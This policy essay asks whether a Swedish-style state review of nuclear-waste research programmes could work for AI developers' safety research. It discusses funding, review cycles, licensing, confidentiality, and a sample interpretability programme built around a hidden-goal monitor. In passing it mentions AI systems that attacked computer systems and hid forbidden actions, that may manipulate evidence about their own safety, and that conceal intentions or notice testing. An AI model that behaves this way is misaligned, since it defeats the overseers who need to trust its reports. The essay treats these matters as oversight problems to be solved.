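All six premises hold fairly well for spent fuel in Sweden, yet the reviews there more often held SKB to its own plans than changed them. The premises are weaker for AI, so a similar review of AI safety research should not be expected to achieve more.

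### A goal to judge plans by

SSM asks whether SKB's plans are likely to lead to safe disposal. Reviewers have disagreed about whether KBS-3 must be the best method or only safe enough, but the goal has stayed the same since 1984. Spent fuel also does not become more dangerous while SKB studies it.

AI developers have no agreed end state. Some safety researchers try to build systems with the right aims, while others work on controls that would hold even if the aims were wrong. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has become dangerous or which safeguards will then be enough. The hazard also grows with each generation of models, so a problem that looked solved can return.

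The best reply is that the state can name the claim a developer has to support and leave the method open. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry already take this form. For example, a developer whose AI systems have enough access to sabotage something important should make a strong argument that they will not do so with catastrophic results. SSM similarly sets an overall level of protection and lets SKB work out how much corrosion a canister can tolerate. A reviewer of AI safety research could then ask which part of the safety argument each project would strengthen.

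Anthropic points out that developers may have very different ideas of what makes such an argument good. An authority would have to set a standard and revise it as models change. It could have a usable goal for the next year or two, but it could not judge, as SSM tries to, whether a company is on course to complete the work.

### Competing companies and the money

Swedish reactor companies gain no advantage over one another by hiding or neglecting waste research. But AI developers compete for the researchers and computing power that safety work needs. OpenAI reportedly never gave its superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

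Competition is also the best reason to make the research compulsory. If every large developer has to do it, none of them falls behind domestic rivals by doing it. Developers in other countries would be exempt unless their own governments imposed the same duty.

A joint programme would resemble Sweden's more closely. Developers could fund one body to study questions they share, such as how to detect that a model is concealing its intentions, and keep research on their own safeguards in-house. But this body would need access to the most capable models, and companies are unlikely to give that to an organisation they share with competitors. Reviewers would also have only one programme and nothing to compare it with, a problem Swedish reviewers had with KBS-3.

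The Swedish inquiry's plan for new reactors, with separate programmes due on the same date, suits AI better.

Sweden's funding system is harder to copy. SKB can estimate the cost of a finished repository, so the state can set fees to match, but nobody can estimate the cost of solving alignment. The state could instead charge large developers a levy that covers only the independent studies reviewers want done in the next year or two. It should hold part of the levy in reserve, because a company's models may remain in use after the company has closed or lost interest in them.

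### Judging research plans

The most direct evidence on the third premise comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions, most of which were derived from real proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs, after which they could revise their scores.

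Working alone, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Discussion did not improve this overall. Agreement with researchers outside the discussion reached 68 per cent only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the person judging felt strongly confident. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept confident judgements in which the scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that experienced researchers agree with these judgements 77 per cent of the time.

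Judging by the recorded discussions, about 37 per cent of the disagreement came from misreading, confusing text, ignorance of earlier work, or doubt about how far a proposal had to answer the question. An authority could reduce these problems with specialist reviewers and more time. The researchers had about six minutes for each proposal in the first round, while SSM takes six months to review a programme. Another 44 per cent came from different expectations about what would work and different views of what mattered most, and more time would probably not remove much of it.

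These results count against any plan to let an authority choose the best research projects, but less against a review like SSM's, which seldom ranks SKB's projects. SSM mostly checks whether SKB has covered the known problems, given reasons for its choices and done what it promised. SSM did not need fine scientific judgement to notice that SKB had submitted almost the same text about SFL twice. Swedish reviewers also disagreed when they had to judge the science. In 2025, KTH and KVA read the same plans for copper research and came to very different conclusions.

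*TASTE* also has limits as evidence. One model wrote all the proposals, so they may have been unusually hard to tell apart. Some researchers judged work outside their field. Agreement is only a proxy for being right, because nobody carried out the projects to see which succeeded.

AI models cannot yet fill the gap. The best one in the August study, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences 60 per cent of the time. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers reversed the order of the two proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers people published that year in four fields outside safety. Experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals lower, above all on their chances of success. That study tested AI as a writer of proposals rather than a reviewer. An authority could still use AI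 to compare a new programme with the last one and list any dropped promises.

Staff numbers are probably a smaller obstacle than access. SSM needed only about a dozen people to review the 2025 programme. The UK government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, and some of its researchers wrote proposals that Baig and colleagues used as models. But the institute has relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily. Anthropic has promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with deeper access than outside evaluators usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support this, including who would pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence.

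Reviewers' access will matter more as AI does more of the research. Anthropic expects that AI systems may eventually produce much of the evidence about their own safety. It says analysts should then consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence, which reviewers of copper research have never had to do.

### Three years is too long

Interpretability research shows how quickly a research plan can go out of date. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to explain neural networks completely by breaking them down into parts that people can understand. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported that the team had changed its priorities substantially over the previous year. It now favours work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

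Some of Lindsey's reasons could hardly have appeared in a 2023 plan. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning may miss more. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team had to help find out why.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team moved within a year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it can test. If either team had filed a three-year programme in 2023, reviewers would have spent much of that period checking its progress on an agenda it was abandoning.

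A yearly cycle would be the obvious remedy. If each programme covered two years, reviewers would see most of the planned work twice, as they do in Sweden, and most of what Lindsey describes would fit within that period.

But the state would have to work much faster. At the pace of the last two Swedish decisions, a ruling on a yearly plan would come shortly before the next plan or after it. The reviewing authority would probably have to make the decision itself, within two or three months.

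Even a year between reviews may become too long. Anthropic is preparing for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Research plans would then go out of date about twice as fast.

Conditions would last longer if they specified a question and let the developer choose the method. Copper corrosion has remained an open question since the first Fud programme, although researchers have changed their experiments many times. The question of whether a model is hiding its intentions is likely to remain open as long. A condition requiring developers to answer it would still have applied after the changes at both companies, but one requiring a particular technique might not have.

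### What could take the place of the licence

SKB was most responsive when it needed a decision. It answered the government's siting conditions one by one before it could start drilling, and it began its large corrosion programme after the Land and Environment Court questioned the safety of the canister. It largely repeated itself on SFL, which does not need a licence for many years. Work on two other repositories may explain some of that delay, but the pattern suggests that a review has much more force when a licence depends on the company's answers.

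AI developers face nothing quite like this over their research plans. California can penalise a company for breaking its own safety framework, but the company can drop a commitment by publishing a new version, as ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out. Missing a goal in Anthropic's roadmap has even milder consequences, since the company says only that this would reflect poorly on it, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

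Requiring approval before a model's release could serve the same purpose as the nuclear licence. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had asked the US Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models and let the government block or delay dangerous releases. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) goes further and proposes a federal regulator that would set minimum standards and check whether companies met them. But a developer can use a model extensively inside the company before releasing it, so approval at release may come too late.

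Governments could require approval earlier, before developers train a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests introducing this in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps need permission, as is already required for a rocket launch or a high-risk biological experiment. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval rules for AI are compatible with US law, but warns that research, like development, can be dangerous. Some experiments might therefore need approval too.

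Such approvals would give reviewers leverage more often than in Sweden, where SKB needs a licence only once for each repository. They would also push developers to focus their research on whatever evidence the next approval required. A research programme would help counter this, because reviewers could ask what the developer was doing about problems that would arise only with later models.

An authority whose only sanction is to stop a training run will hesitate to use it over a late study, so it would need smaller sanctions as well. It could fine the developer, or commission the missing study and bill the company for it, as SSM can in principle do under the Nuclear Activities Act. If the authority could neither withhold approval nor impose sanctions, outsiders would still learn from the review what companies were planning, but a company could ignore its conditions with little consequence.

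### Publishing the plans

SKB can publish most of its research because nobody could use its corrosion data to hurt people or build a competing repository. AI developers have better reasons for secrecy. A plan to repair a weak safeguard shows attackers where to look, and a plan for alignment research may reveal how a company trains its models. Anthropic says it removes passages from its public roadmap both to protect against attackers and to protect its intellectual property. Published details of how a company monitors its models could also end up in the models' training data.

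These reasons apply to only part of the research, such as a list of questions that get past a safeguard against biological weapons. By contrast, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a new way to turn a model's internal activity into text, which Anthropic used to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. They published the method with training code and working versions for several open models. A company that can publish a method in this detail can usually also publish a plan to improve it.

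Developers could put such details in a confidential annex. The authority should decide what goes into it, because developers will be tempted to include work that is only late or embarrassing. The public programme should also name the subject of each confidential item, so that readers know what is being withheld.

An annex would help the authority but not other readers. In 2025, two Swedish state agencies had trouble judging SKB's research when the details were in documents for SSM. The authority could clear some university researchers to read the annex, but it would have to choose them in advance, and nobody chose the KTH researchers who raised the question of copper in oxygen-free water. If only approved experts had been able to read about the canister, SSM might have heard that objection much later or not at all.

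### How a review could make research worse

Writing a safety research programme usually takes time away from the research itself, because the researchers are the people best placed to write it. SKB took almost eleven months to produce the supplement that the government ordered in January 2000. Anthropic already has to write a risk report every three to six months under its own policy, along with its roadmap and the reports on its models.

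A condition can also force a developer to continue useless work. If a regulator had required Anthropic's routine check of its training data, the company could not have dropped the check when it found nothing new. A good reviewer might still have asked whether the check could find anything, which could be tested by planting a few errors in the data. Conditions that expire after a year would limit the waste, and developers could reuse documents they had already written for other laws.

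Committing too early to one method, as happened with KBS-3, would do more damage. In AI, regulators could have made this mistake with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. Many researchers had high hopes for them in 2024, but DeepMind's team later published negative results on practical tasks and turned to other methods. A regulator who made sparse autoencoders compulsory in 2024 would have been following respectable scientific opinion, and companies might still have to use them and report the results.

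Researchers can also abandon an approach too soon. The teams at Anthropic and DeepMind both moved towards shorter-term work within about a year of each other. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* includes, among the examples that influenced DeepMind's change, a study by Anthropic's team of whether a Claude model knew it was being tested. Each team may well have made the right choice, but together they have left fewer people working on a complete explanation of neural networks.

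Neither company is responsible for that gap, and a reviewer who read only one of their plans would not see it. An authority that received every developer's plan on the same day could notice it and pay a small group to continue the older approach. The Council wanted something similar for alternatives to KBS-3. For AI, seeing all the plans together may be more valuable than the power to correct any single company's plan.

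### A possible AI version

The Swedish rules would need different settings for AI, and the table gives one workable combination. Its threshold for inclusion is the one Anthropic proposed to Congress for safety testing, according to Quartz.

| | Fud programme | Possible AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Reactor companies jointly, through SKB | Each developer separately, if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development |
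| How often | Every three years | Every year, on the same date for all |
| Period planned in detail | At least six years | Two years |
| Time for review and decision | 9 to 15 months in the last two cycles | Three months |
| Who sets conditions | The government | The reviewing authority |
| How long a condition lasts | As the government decides | One year, unless the authority renews it |
| What a developer risks | Orders, fines and, in extreme cases, its reactor licence | Fines, the bill for a missing study, and delay in approval for the next training run |
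| Publication | The whole programme | The programme without a confidential annex |

Developers could also state how likely they think they are to meet each goal. Anthropic does this for the goals archived in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It was only moderately confident that its internal testing could outperform the public at finding weaknesses, but it reached that goal almost three months early. After a few cycles, reviewers could see whether a company was setting easy targets or regularly promising too much.

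### An interpretability programme under review

Suppose an imaginary developer files a short interpretability programme in January 2027, with the overview and the more detailed plan that section 12 of the Nuclear Activities Act requires. The programme might read as follows:

> *Overview.* The developer may need a monitor that detects hidden goals from a model's internal activity, a way to trace unwanted behaviour back to the training that caused it, a test of whether explanations of internal activity are true, and a way to predict what a model will learn from new data. *Plan for 2027 and 2028.* In 2027, eight researchers will build a tool that turns internal activity into text, and the developer will use it to monitor models that work for its own staff. By June 2028, the researchers will compare the tool with simpler detectors on 20 models trained to have hidden goals. By December 2028, the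 developer will decide whether to use the monitor as evidence when it releases a model.

A reviewer could examine this under the four headings that SSM has to use.

**Planned research and development.** The developer would use the monitor for months before measuring how well it works, so the measurement should come earlier. The programme also schedules no work on whether the explanations are true, although the overview lists this as a need. This work is urgent because of how the method published by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trains its two models. One model describes the internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, but does not explicitly reward faithful or easily understood descriptions. In principle, the models could develop wording that allows accurate reconstruction but misleads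 people.

The developer can cite encouraging results from others. In the check of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed that it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents that used the method were also better than agents without it at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These results show that the method can find problems, but not how many it misses, which anyone relying on a monitor needs to know.

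Of the alternative methods, the plan includes simpler detectors but leaves out reverse-engineering, behavioural tests and the model's written reasoning. SKI's old test would help here by requiring the developer to show either that an alternative is worse or that finding out would cost too much for the likely benefit. The developer could answer, as Lindsey does for Anthropic's team, that safety work needs help from interpretability now and reverse-engineering is a long-term project. The reviewer should accept this if the developer also explains what result would make it reconsider.

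**Intended measures.** The developer does not say what it will do if the monitor performs badly. It could improve the monitor, rely on other evidence or delay a release, with very different consequences for safety. The timetable is also a risk, since Anthropic has warned that applying interpretability techniques to a new model may take longer than the time available before release.

None of this would justify rejecting the programme. By SSM's standards, it is a reasonable plan with some gaps, and the authority could approve it with one condition:

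> By 31 December 2027, the developer shall have an independent team test the main method the developer is then using to detect hidden goals in its models. The team shall create the test models. The developer shall publish how many hidden goals the method missed and how many false alarms it raised, with the same figures for at least one simpler method. In its next programme, the developer shall explain what it has changed because of the results.

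The developer can replace its text tool without breaching this condition, which applies to whatever method it is using. An inspector can easily check whether the test took place and the figures were published. SSM's proposed condition on SFL is less demanding, since SKB could meet it by presenting plans during a consultation.

The condition has no pass mark because nobody yet knows how many missed goals would be tolerable. Whoever approves the next training run would have to interpret the figures, and should be cautious about a good result because goals researchers plant may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident.

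The review would have a real but modest effect under the test for steering. The developer had already planned a comparison, but the review would make it happen six months earlier, with independent testers and published results.
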